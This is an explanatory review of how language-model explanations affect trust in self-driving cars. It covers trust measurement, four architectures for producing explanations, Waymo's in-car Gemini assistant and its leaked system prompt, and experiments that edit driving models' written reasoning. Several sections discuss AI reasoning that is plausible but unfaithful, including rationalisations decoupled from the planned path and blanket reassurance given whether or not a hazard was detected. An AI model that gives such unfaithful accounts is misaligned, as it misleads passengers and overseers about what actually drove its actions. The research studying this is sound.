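# How explanations written by language models affect trust in self-driving cars

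## What does it mean for an explanation to improve trust in a self-driving car?

In a self-driving car, a driving system (the software and sensors that steer, brake and accelerate) does some or all of a human driver's work. It acts on measurements that people in the car cannot see, so its decisions can puzzle them. Researchers have therefore tried giving them explanations, which are statements of what the car is doing or will do, and why. In most experiments, the researchers wrote these statements in advance. More recently, they have begun to be produced by language models, which are large neural networks trained to produce text. Some language models also take images or video as input.

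A self-driving car on an empty suburban street slows to 20 km/h with no obstacle in sight, and a voice in the cabin says there is a school ahead on the left. Seconds later, a school appears from behind some trees. The street and school in this example come from *Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), an online experiment with 206 people, nearly all of them active drivers. Participants saw still pictures of the view over the dashboard, with a display that showed either a little or a lot of what the car was processing. The voice was not part of the experiment. The assumption for now is that it gives the real reason the car slowed, though a fluent explanation from a language model may not.

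### Who can use the explanation

How a person can use an explanation depends on their role, which depends on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering body SAE grades automation from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the car can drive wherever a person could. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes the person's role at each level.

At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and is fully responsible. This driver can check the car's explanation against the road, and brake or steer if the explanation makes no sense. At level 3, for example in a system built for traffic jams, the driver may stop watching the road but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. A driver who looks up from reading can then use the explanation to work out what is happening outside.

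A level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as the streets where a driverless taxi operates. Its passenger can use the sentence about the school only for reassurance or to decide whether to ride again. Staff who look after a fleet from a remote centre could use the same sentence to judge whether the car needs help. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross, or a driver behind deciding whether to overtake, can't hear a voice in the cabin and has to go by the car's movements or a signal on its outside. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) studied how traffic signals and the car's driving behaviour relate to pedestrians' trust.

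In a handover at level 3, the driver has to do more than take the wheel. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a takeover as a process in which the driver interprets the request, regains situation awareness and takes back the controls. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. On the suburban street, the driver would see the school, realise that children may be about, and expect the car to stay slow. A driver who has watched passively for a long time, or has been busy with something else, may have lost all three parts of this awareness. An explanation might restore some of them sooner, or it might take up attention that the driver needs for the road. Experiments on takeovers are needed to find out which happens.

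### Trust, reliance and the match with the car's ability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the most widely used definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour, which in a car means leaving the driving system in control instead of stepping in.

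Trust and reliance often go together, but Lee and See say that trust guides reliance without determining it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. They cite a study of a navigation aid in which the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly note that people also rely on language models to save time or effort. For example, someone who distrusts driverless taxis may still take one because it is raining.

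Whether trust or reliance is good depends on what the car can do. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities, so that it is high where the car is competent and low where it is not. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is the opposite error. Kraus and colleagues (2019) point out in *The more you know* that a distrustful driver drives manually in conditions where the automation would have driven more safely and efficiently.

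*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) defines overtrust as a driver trusting the system when it cannot handle the task. Its example is a fatal crash in the United States in 2016, in which the camera of a level 2 car failed to detect a white truck and trailer crossing the highway in strong sunlight. The driver had held the steering wheel for 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before the crash. This is evidence that the driver relied on the car. The driver probably also overtrusted it, but that is an inference. Liu and Hiraoka argue that nobody can observe overtrust directly, because the driver does not fully know what the system can handle and the system cannot directly measure the driver's attitude.

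The harm from trusting a car too much or too little depends on its level of automation. Walker and colleagues consider overtrust the greater danger at the lower levels, where a person has to catch the car's mistakes. At levels 4 and 5, they expect the main problem to be people refusing to use a car that drives well. An explanation that only makes people more comfortable might therefore do some good in a driverless taxi but real damage in a level 2 car, even if the wording is the same.

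Lee and See add two refinements that matter especially for explanations: resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between degrees of ability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the car's competence produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An explanation that mentions a specific school on the car's street could improve both, because it gives the listener something to check. It could also reassure the listener more generally and raise trust in all conditions, including heavy rain on a road with no markings.

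They advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also warned against making automation a conversational partner without careful testing, since speech can lead people to attribute human characteristics to a machine and form false expectations of it. That warning fits a language model that can chat with a passenger better than it fit the synthetic speech of 2004.

### How researchers measure trust

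The simplest way to measure trust is to ask. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, developed a questionnaire for trust in one particular driving situation, as distinct from a person's general attitude to automation. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), participants answered it straight after each of six videos, using a seven-point scale. They rated these six statements (paraphrased):

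- I trusted the automation in this situation.
- I would have performed better than the car.
- The car did well enough for me to do something else.
- The situation was risky.
- The car made a safe judgment.
- The car reacted appropriately to its surroundings.

Holthausen found that the scale measured something separable from general trust, and that scores after a video of a near-failure differed from scores after videos without one. The scale can therefore detect that one situation went badly. Other questionnaires cover longer periods. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), an experiment on car explanations, participants filled in a survey after each of four drives, rating the car's competence, its predictability and their overall trust in it, among other things. Each rating covers the whole drive, so it cannot show whether participants trusted the car highly at the right moments.

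People also don't have to act on their answers to a questionnaire. Participants in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) said whether they would rather rely on the car or take control if the situation occurred in the real world. This question comes close to measuring reliance, but the choice is hypothetical.

Trust scores can also rise without any explanation. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and others in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They also tended to forget limitations they had read about in the manual but never encountered on the road. If trust rises over a single drive with explanations, an experimenter therefore needs a comparable group that drove without them to tell whether the explanations caused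 the gain.

Researchers can also measure trust through behaviour, by counting how often people brake or take the wheel and using eye-tracking to record how often they look at the road. Walker and colleagues cite work by Hergeth and others that found a strong relationship between reported trust and how often drivers monitored the system. But the two kinds of measure do not always agree. In the simulator study reported in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), questionnaire scores varied with the system's accuracy, while the behavioural measure varied only with how much participants trusted the system before the drive. The researchers took the two measurements at different times, which may explain part of the difference. Behaviour also does not show people's reasons, since a driver may look away from the road because they trust the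 car or because they are bored. A passenger in a driverless taxi has few controls to use, which leaves researchers less behaviour to measure.

Researchers can use body sensors to monitor a person continuously, without interrupting the drive to ask questions. They record heart rate, skin conductance and sometimes brain activity. These signals are hard to interpret. Azimi and colleagues list the same signals as markers of workload, stress, fatigue and general arousal. If the driver's skin conductance jumps when the car slows on the suburban street, the cause could be distrust or the braking itself.

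Walker and colleagues say that many trust measures lack objectivity, reliability and validity, and they recommend combining different kinds of measures, such as a questionnaire and eye-tracking. This helps establish what a person felt and did, but not whether their trust in the car was justified.

### Relying on the car when it is right

To tell whether an explanation improves trust, researchers have to compare what people do when a system is right with what they do when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that made this comparison for people taking advice from AI systems. In their review, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. They found no agreed way to score the comparison. Interventions meant to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative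 effects in five, and no explicit effect in six. Many of these studies dealt with education or business decisions, so the counts may not apply to cars, but they are a reason not to assume that a feature improves reliance because it looks helpful.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses an existing method that records each person's decision before they see the advice. One score measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and another measures how often people who were right keep their view when the advice is incorrect. Both scores would ideally equal 1. The method suits a doctor reading scans better than a driver, because a driver in a moving car rarely has time to make a decision first.

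A simple score for comparing explanations in a car is the percentage of the time that a person relies on the car when it is right, minus the percentage when it is wrong. Someone who relied on it whenever it was right, and never otherwise, would score 100 percentage points, while someone who always or never relied on it would score zero.

As an invented example, suppose a driver meets 100 situations. The car handles 90 of them well and 10 badly. Without explanations, the driver relies on the car in 63 of the 90 and 5 of the 10. Explanation A raises reliance by 20 percentage points in both groups. Explanation B raises it by the same amount, but only in the situations the car handles well.

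| | Relies, of 90 handled well | Relies, of 10 handled badly | Relies, of all 100 | Difference between the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 (70%) | 5 (50%) | 68 | 20 points |
| Explanation A | 81 (90%) | 7 (70%) | 88 | 20 points |
| Explanation B | 81 (90%) | 5 (50%) | 86 | 40 points |

Explanation A makes the driver more willing to rely on the car in general, but the driver learns nothing from it about when to do so. They make 18 fewer needless interventions, but they also fail to intervene in two more failures than before. With explanation B, the driver also makes 18 fewer needless interventions and is no worse at catching the car's mistakes. A questionnaire at the end of the drive could easily show the same gain in trust for both, such as from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

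The number of correct choices the driver makes also barely distinguishes A from B. It rises from 68 without explanations to 84 with A and 86 with B, because good situations are so common that almost anything that encourages reliance looks like an improvement. For a related reason, Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the system or switching, since these measures don't show whether the reliance was appropriate.

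The difference can also grow while trust falls. A third explanation might include a warning when the car's confidence is low. With it, the driver still relies on the car in 63 of the 90 cases but in only 3 of the 10, so the difference is again 40 points. They rely on the car less often overall and might well give it a lower trust score, but they catch two failures they would otherwise have missed.

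The subtraction treats a needless intervention and a missed failure as comparable errors, though the first may briefly annoy the driver and the second may kill someone. With only ten bad situations, one changed decision moves the result by ten points. The measure also fits drivers at levels 2 and 3 far better than passengers who cannot take control. Still, unlike a trust score, it separates whether trust rises from whether it rises in the situations that the car handles well. A questionnaire and a comparison group can show whether trust rises, but to find out where it rises, researchers have to include situations that they know the car handles badly.

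## How does a language model come to explain a car's driving?

An explanation must contain information about the driving system to help someone tell what the car handles well from what it handles badly. How much it contains depends on what the language model receives as input. A model that receives only a view of the road can produce the same sentence as one connected to the car's planning software, so a passenger could not tell from the sentence which model produced it.

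Engineers have used four arrangements to have a language model explain a car's driving, and an invented example helps to compare them. A car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing 25 metres ahead, and at the same moment a traffic light 45 metres ahead turns yellow. The car brakes, and a passenger asks why. The true answer could be the pedestrian, the light or both.

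### A commentator outside the driving system

In 2023, the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, a language model that commented on a drive and answered questions about it. The model used camera images and data on the car's motion to produce text, which did not control the brakes or steering. Wayve trained it partly on recordings of drivers who described aloud what they were doing, so its comments resembled what a person might say while driving the same way.

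In the example, a commentator of this kind can report that the car is slowing, that a pedestrian is on the crossing and that the light is yellow, but it has to guess how these facts are connected. The guess will usually be right, since engineers build driving systems to brake for pedestrians. But suppose the driving system failed to detect the pedestrian and braked only for the light. The commentator would probably still name the pedestrian, and the passenger would conclude that the car detects people on crossings, even though it had just failed to do so. The commentator could justify saying that the car is braking and that there is a pedestrian on the crossing and a yellow light beyond, but not that the car is braking because of either one.

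The separation also helps, because an outside commentator works with any driving system and describes the road without relying on what that system has detected. If the commentator reports a pedestrian and the car does not slow, a supervising driver has a reason to brake.

### A narrator that receives the car's data

A narrator receives data from the driving system itself, such as the objects it has detected and the action it has chosen. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) built a narrator for a simulated taxi in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*. A neural network drives the taxi, and it learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties for the results.

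Once a second, the network receives eight numbers: the passenger's command, the car's speed, the speed limit, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front, the distance and colour of the next traffic light, and the distance to the nearest pedestrian crossing the street. The network then raises or lowers the car's speed by up to 3 metres per second, or leaves it unchanged. It cannot steer, because the simulated road has only one lane in each direction.

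Three modules, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, handle the language:

1. The first module turns a spoken request into one of three commands (fast, comfort or stop) and asks the passenger to confirm it.
2. The second module receives the command, a description of the car's action and a summary of what lies within 50 metres. It decides only whether to explain. Its instructions allow an explanation when the action clearly conflicts with the passenger's request, or delays it, for a safety reason.
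3. The third module receives the same information and writes a short explanation. Its instructions tell it to give the most safety-relevant reason nearby, in a friendly and reassuring tone.

Unlike an outside commentator, this narrator receives the information that the driving system has detected the pedestrian, but it does not receive the reason for the braking. The network outputs a change of speed, and the third module picks a likely cause from the list of nearby things. If a person were 25 metres away and a yellow light 45 metres away, it would probably name the person, whichever of the two had led the network to brake. The information it has could support the statement "The car is braking, and it has detected someone on the crossing".

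An explanation can be far from how this network works, as the way it learned to stop shows. In early attempts, the network either stopped too soon or learned to break the rules. Braoui and colleagues therefore placed an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever a light turned yellow or red or a pedestrian appeared, and the network learned to stop as if behind another car. In the example, it might be responding mainly to its distance from the invisible vehicle. "Someone is crossing" would still be a good answer for a passenger if the pedestrian had triggered that vehicle. But a yellow light also triggers one, and the narrator has no direct information about which mattered.

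Braoui and colleagues tested some parts of their system more thoroughly than others. The driving network completed 25 simulated runs in each of its two styles, fast and comfort, without a collision. The first language module classified 32 of 33 requests correctly, but mistook a request to stop for a request for a comfortable ride. The researchers themselves judged the two modules that decide on and write explanations, using examples from simulated drives. No passengers took part, unlike in the user study of a GPT-4 interpreter described later under passengers' trust.

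One of their examples begins "I'm slowing down slightly because we're approaching a traffic light just ahead", which fits the situation. Another, which they call representative, gives merging smoothly with traffic ahead as the car's reason for accelerating. But the road has one lane in each direction and the car cannot steer, so it isn't merging in the usual sense. A driver might say something similar, so a reader who checked only whether the explanation sounded reasonable could easily miss the problem.

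A narrator also needs data that a program can put into words. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) explains that older driving systems consist of separate modules that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. These modules pass each other readable results, such as boxes around detected objects. Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that a jointly trained network turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. The network produces no list of detected pedestrians for a narrator to use unless its designers add that output.

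### A driving model that writes before it plans

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path or control commands for the car. The text it writes before the path is its stated reasoning.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo, introduced in 2025, has two main parts. The first is a model that receives video from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, then writes a short statement of what the car should do and which things in the scene are the reason. The second is a diffusion decoder, which uses the first part's output to refine random noise, step by step, into a path for the car. NVIDIA trained the model on examples whose written reasons connect a driving decision to causes in the scene.

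In the example, the first part might write "stop for the pedestrian on the crossing", and the decoder might then produce a path that ends before the crossing. Unlike a narrator's sentence, this one is written before the car brakes, so it could have influenced the braking. A cabin display could justifiably show the message "Before planning this path, the model wrote that it should stop for the pedestrian". Saying that the car stopped for that reason requires testing whether the written reasoning affects the path, because a decoder may also use the camera images directly.

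*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers of 130 methods for reasoning in driving models, treats the weak link between what a model writes and how it drives as a central weakness of written reasoning. A model can describe a scene correctly and still plan a poor path. The text can also be a rationalisation that looks like reasoning, even though a separate component produced the action.

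They attribute part of the difficulty to a mismatch between words and movement. "Rubbish bin" and "stalled car" mean very different things, but a driver avoids both in the same way. Conversely, "stop for the pedestrian" could describe a path that ends five metres before the crossing or one that ends on it. Language leaves out most of the geometry that separates a safe stop from a dangerous one. Some of the surveyed methods therefore reason with predicted images, maps of occupied space or internal numbers instead of sentences. If this improves a car's driving, it may also leave less explanation to give passengers.

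### A model that reruns the scene

A language model can also test a possible cause before naming it. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called AXIS, in which the model queries a traffic simulator.

AXIS builds on a psychological theory of how people select causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drinking, although the crash also required the tree. According to the theory, people imagine similar situations and choose the factor that correlates with the outcome. In this case, they imagine the car crashing only when the driver is drunk.

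When a user asks why a vehicle did something, AXIS gives the language model a written record of the scene, and the model chooses one of four queries. "Remove" takes a vehicle out of the scene from the start. "What if" makes a vehicle do something different from a given moment, such as staying in its lane. "Add" puts in another vehicle, and "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result as text, including measures of how well the vehicle did. The model drafts an explanation, then either sends another query or stops. After at most ten rounds, and about five on average, it writes a final answer based on everything it has received.

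In the example, the model could remove the pedestrian from the simulation. If the car then kept its speed over the crossing and braked later for the light, AXIS could justify the explanation "Without the pedestrian, the car would have braked later, for the light". If the car braked the same way as before, that would be a reason to leave the pedestrian out of the explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS only on scenes with vehicles, but removing a pedestrian would follow the same logic.

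In one of their scenes, a vehicle cuts in front of another and slows to turn right, and the second vehicle moves into the left lane. Given only the record of the scene, GPT-4.1 wrote that the first vehicle had created space for the second to move ahead. When it could also query the simulator, it correctly wrote that the second vehicle had changed lanes to avoid slowing down.

The method depends on a simulator that reproduces how the real car and the people around it behave. In these experiments, planning programs drove every vehicle on a simplified two-dimensional map. For a car on the road, engineers would have to rerun its actual driving system and predict how everyone else would have reacted. If those predictions were wrong, AXIS could name the wrong cause, and the simulations would seem to support it.

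To measure the simulator's benefit, Gyevnár and colleagues had five language models explain ten scenes with and without it. Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, replaced human judges and scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the researchers' own. With the simulator, scores rose by 0.23 to 0.64 points for all five models. Claude also used the explanations to predict where a vehicle was heading. The simulator raised its accuracy by 14 to 23 percentage points when it used four of the models' explanations and made no difference when it used the fifth's.

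Other results were mixed. Claude's predictions of the vehicle's next action improved for two models and got worse for three. Claude also gave three of the five lower ratings for how complete, satisfying, detailed and trustworthy their explanations were, although one of these drops was tiny. The researchers looked at Claude's reasons and found that it often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people might not want.

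The reported gains in correctness are probably too high. For each question, the researchers reported the round whose explanation scored best on correctness and preference combined. They had no such series of rounds to choose from for the explanations written without a simulator. A car answering a passenger would also not have an expert's preferences to help it choose among drafts. The accuracy figures are uncertain too, with standard errors of about 10 percentage points.

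AXIS did worst when an explanation depended on something unusual or hidden. The models mostly ignored irrational behaviour by other vehicles, and none of their what-if questions involved it. Although the researchers told them that some vehicles might be out of sight, the models either failed to find the hidden cause or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. These failures matter for trust because passengers are especially likely to want an explanation when a car slows for something they cannot see.

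### When to speak and when to stay silent

A driving model takes time to write an explanation, and a passenger needs more time to hear it. Tang and colleagues report a comparison in which a model that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds. A car moving at 10 metres per second would travel about 66 metres in that time. OneVL, a model that uses six sets of internal numbers instead of written reasoning, took 4.46 seconds and scored slightly better on planning. Both times come from a research benchmark and are far too long for emergency braking.

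To save time, some systems write out their reasoning only in difficult situations. Others learn from written reasoning during training but do not write any out when they drive. Passengers using the second kind have no reasoning to read, so its makers would need to add a narrator or some other source of explanations.

Speaking an explanation aloud takes time, even if the model generates it quickly. The full traffic-light explanation from Braoui and colleagues has 28 words, because the model also mentioned a smooth stop and the passenger's safety. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, it takes about 11 seconds to say. A car slowing by 3 metres per second every second would stop from 36 km/h in just over three seconds. It matters little if a taxi passenger hears the reason after the car has stopped, but that would be too late for a driver deciding whether to brake.

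The school on the suburban street was easier to explain in time because a car can locate a school from a map and mention it before it comes into view. A car has no such warning when a pedestrian suddenly steps out. A short phrase such as "person crossing" may be all it can usefully say during the event, and it can give its reasons later.

A car that explained every small change of speed would soon become tiresome. Braoui and colleagues found that explanations of minor adjustments added little, even though their second module was supposed to filter them out. The module's rule also makes the explanation depend on what the passenger asked for. If the passenger asked to go fast, the car explains why it braked for the pedestrian, because braking conflicts with that request, but if they asked for a comfortable ride and the car brakes gently, it gives no explanation.

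This rule has a more serious consequence when the driving system makes a mistake. Suppose it fails to detect the pedestrian and keeps its speed. Nothing conflicts with the request for a fast ride, and the narrator's list contains no pedestrian, so the car says nothing. The passenger would hear explanations when the car drove cautiously but not when it missed a hazard. After enough rides, they might reasonably believe that the car detects everything. A narrator could counter this by telling the passenger when the driving system is uncertain, but only if that system can detect and report its own uncertainty.

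AXIS avoids unwanted speech by waiting for a question. It suits conversations after the event because it takes five rounds on average, which involve about ten calls to a language model as well as the simulations. It also needs a fairly large model. When Gyevnár and colleagues tried models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), the models copied text from the record instead of proposing useful queries.

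### What cars in service can say

Most of these systems are research projects. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has put a language model in cars that the public can use, but the model has none of the four connections to the driving. In July, Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced a test version of Google's Gemini for the Ojai, a vehicle built for its taxi service. *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that all Ojai riders could use it by late August.

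Riders press a button to start the Gemini assistant. They can then use it to change the temperature, ask about the trip, learn the history of a monument or request that the car pull over. Waymo says Gemini does not otherwise control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes the assistant as entirely independent of the Waymo Driver, Waymo's driving system. If the companies' descriptions are accurate, the assistant has less information about the drive than LINGO-1 had. If a rider asked why the car had just braked, it could describe how Waymo's cars work in general, but it would have no data on whether a pedestrian had stepped out.

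Instructions from before the launch went further and told the assistant to "NEVER speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" what the Waymo Driver was doing in real time. The assistant was supposed to decline politely and then say something general about safety. Wong published these instructions, which were found in the code of Waymo's app, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. Dataconomy (2025) reported them after Wong posted about them on 24 December 2025.

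If an assistant has no driving data, refusing to explain is better than making up a plausible cause. The general reassurance in the instructions is harder to defend. They suggested telling a rider who sounded nervous that the Waymo Driver "sees all around the vehicle" and keeps a safe distance from everything it sees. A rider would hear this whether the car had detected a pedestrian or missed them, so if it raised trust, it would do so in both cases.

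The released assistant may have different instructions. When Wong published the draft, a Waymo spokesperson said that the company was always trying out features and that some might never reach riders. At least one rule has changed since then. The draft told the assistant to direct riders to a button on the screen if they wanted to pull over, but the released version accepts the request by voice. Even if the ban on explaining the driving has been dropped, the assistant couldn't explain it reliably because it lacks driving data.

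Tesla also sells cars with a chatbot, Grok. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla’s Grok Playbook Meets Its Match* reports that an update in summer 2026 let Grok handle climate control, phone calls, music and questions about the vehicle. The article describes Grok as separate from Tesla's driving system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs a driver to supervise it, as level 2 systems do. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that since version 12, released in 2024, the driving system has been a single neural network that takes in camera images and operates the car's controls. A chatbot that can answer questions about the car does not necessarily have any information about why the car braked.

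Nebot and Berrio Perez list Mercedes-Benz's partnership with NVIDIA among the industry's plans to start offering supervised end-to-end driving in passenger cars in 2026. NVIDIA also makes Alpamayo, but a plan to supply driving software does not show that the cars will write out their reasoning or that drivers will be able to read it.

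## Do the explanations describe what actually moved the car?

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the car's action, and plausible if it sounds right to the listener. If the car at the crossing brakes only for the yellow light, an explanation that names the pedestrian is plausible but unfaithful. The passenger can't catch the error by looking out of the window, because a person really is crossing.

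Any trust the passenger gains from such an explanation doesn't depend on whether the car can detect people, so it could match the car's competence only by luck.

A faithful explanation can be false. If a car brakes because it mistook a shadow for a speed bump, "slowing for a speed bump" is faithful. It is also useful to a supervising driver, who can see that there is no bump.

A VLA writes its stated reasoning before it plans a path, so researchers can change the text and see whether the path changes. Most of the evidence comes from these tests. All the studies used research models, some with publicly released weights and others trained for the experiments. None tested the software of a car that the public can buy or hail.

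NVIDIA tried to build faithfulness into Alpamayo's training examples. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises earlier datasets whose written reasons only described the surroundings or cited events that happened after the decision. NVIDIA's own examples include only the factors that motivated the decision. Such examples teach a model to write reasons that a person would accept as causes, but the model's path may not depend on those reasons.

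### Driving without the reasoning

One way to find out is to train a model without any reasoning and see if it drives worse. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, did this with about 50,000 examples from recordings of real driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example after receiving the path that the human driver went on to take. The researchers then trained several versions of a vision-language model, each with different information, and scored their driving over three seconds in simulation:

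| What the model had | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Cameras, written reasoning, speed, past positions and route | 92.4 |
| The same, without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| The same, without written reasoning or cameras | 92.5 |
| Cameras and written reasoning only | 79.2 |

Removing the model's reasoning made almost no difference, even when the cameras were removed too. Its planning depended on the car's speed, past positions and route. Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene, and the score barely changed (92.2). They then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the model reasoned correctly from the images but planned a path in the opposite direction.

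One interpretation, called the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, is that current training methods produce reasoning as a by-product that does not cause the plan.

The results support the hypothesis for these models, but the task made decoupling easy. If a model can score 92.5 without cameras, the test rarely requires it to see the road. Over three seconds, a car that carries on as before will usually end up close to where a human driver would have gone. Passengers are more likely to want an explanation when that isn't true, such as when someone steps into the road. The average score could also stay the same while individual paths changed, and Song and colleagues did not report how much the paths changed when they replaced the decision.

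### Editing the reasoning

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a university in South Korea, edited the reasoning that a driving model had written for a scene and had the same model plan the path again from the same images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports how far the paths moved.

The four models tested were AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its path as one continuous sequence. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes a compressed summary to its planner.

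Three of the edits changed the driving decision in the text. In the first, another language model rewrote the decision, for example by turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right. The second used a fixed template to negate the decision, so "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" became a statement that the path was clear and the car should continue at its current speed. The third inserted a decision from a different scene. As controls, the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless characters.

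Even a harmless change of wording can shift the path a little. The researchers therefore also had each model plan from a paraphrase of its reasoning, and subtracted the change that this caused:

**Effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)**

Here, D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. The original path is the one the model plans from its own unedited reasoning. If negating the decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 0.3 metres, the effect of the negation would be the difference, 0.6 metres.

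The researchers used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. To have something to compare the effects with, they also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. These are the average effects in metres:

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
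|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | under 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on what it meant. Deleting the text moved their paths further than any change to the decision stated in it did. For ORION, changing the stated decision moved the path slightly less than paraphrasing the text did.

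Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its explanations. All three edits that changed the stated decision moved its path by about half a metre or more. The largest effect was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, the highest percentage for any such edit in the study. But deleting the explanation moved the path no further than paraphrasing it. It seems that a contrary explanation can change the model's path, but that the model hardly needs its usual explanation to plan its usual path. If Alpamayo-1.5 writes that it should stop for a pedestrian and then stops, it might well have stopped without writing anything.

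Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to the rewritten decision. Manalu and colleagues write that the two Alpamayo models differ only in their final training, which for Alpamayo-1.5 also included reinforcement learning. But *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference in their responses.

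### How much is 19 per cent?

The 19% figure doesn't measure how much of Alpamayo-1.5's driving the text determines. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the signals all at once, while an edit changes one decision. A path that fully follows the edited text might move by only a metre or so if the decision changes from nudging right to nudging left, but its end should move by tens of metres if the decision changes from stopping to keeping going. The reported average mixes both kinds of change. A better comparison would be the distance between the model's paths when it writes one decision or the other by itself, but Manalu and colleagues don't report this.

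*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the record of the car's recent motion changed Alpamayo-1.5's planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The text's influence on forward movement would look much smaller if it were compared with the effect of removing that record instead of the effect of blanking the cameras.

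A small effect may also partly reflect a model that gives priority to its cameras over the edited text, which is safer. When the text is changed to say that the path is clear, the cameras still show the pedestrian. A car that followed the text would score well on this test of faithfulness but hit the pedestrian. Even so, a small effect means that the written reason was not the only thing controlling the car's path, and perhaps not the main one.

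Nguyen and colleagues at Uber removed this conflict by testing Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty simulated road. At every planning step, they replaced the model's reasoning with text about a car that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than with the model's own reasoning. An invented pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres, so the text can clearly make this model brake.

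This conflicts with the KAIST result less than it seems to. In a single plan, the false text about the invented car shortened the distance covered in two seconds by only 0.39 metres. The effect grew because the researchers repeated the text at each step and the car had already slowed down each time it planned again. The simulator probably enlarged the effect too, because Alpamayo learned from real camera images and may have relied less on the unfamiliar simulated ones. Nguyen and colleagues consider their figures upper bounds.

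Another of their tests produced reasoning that was false but apparently faithful. On a quiet simulated suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. A passenger who read the original text could have correctly concluded that the car was responding to things that weren't there.

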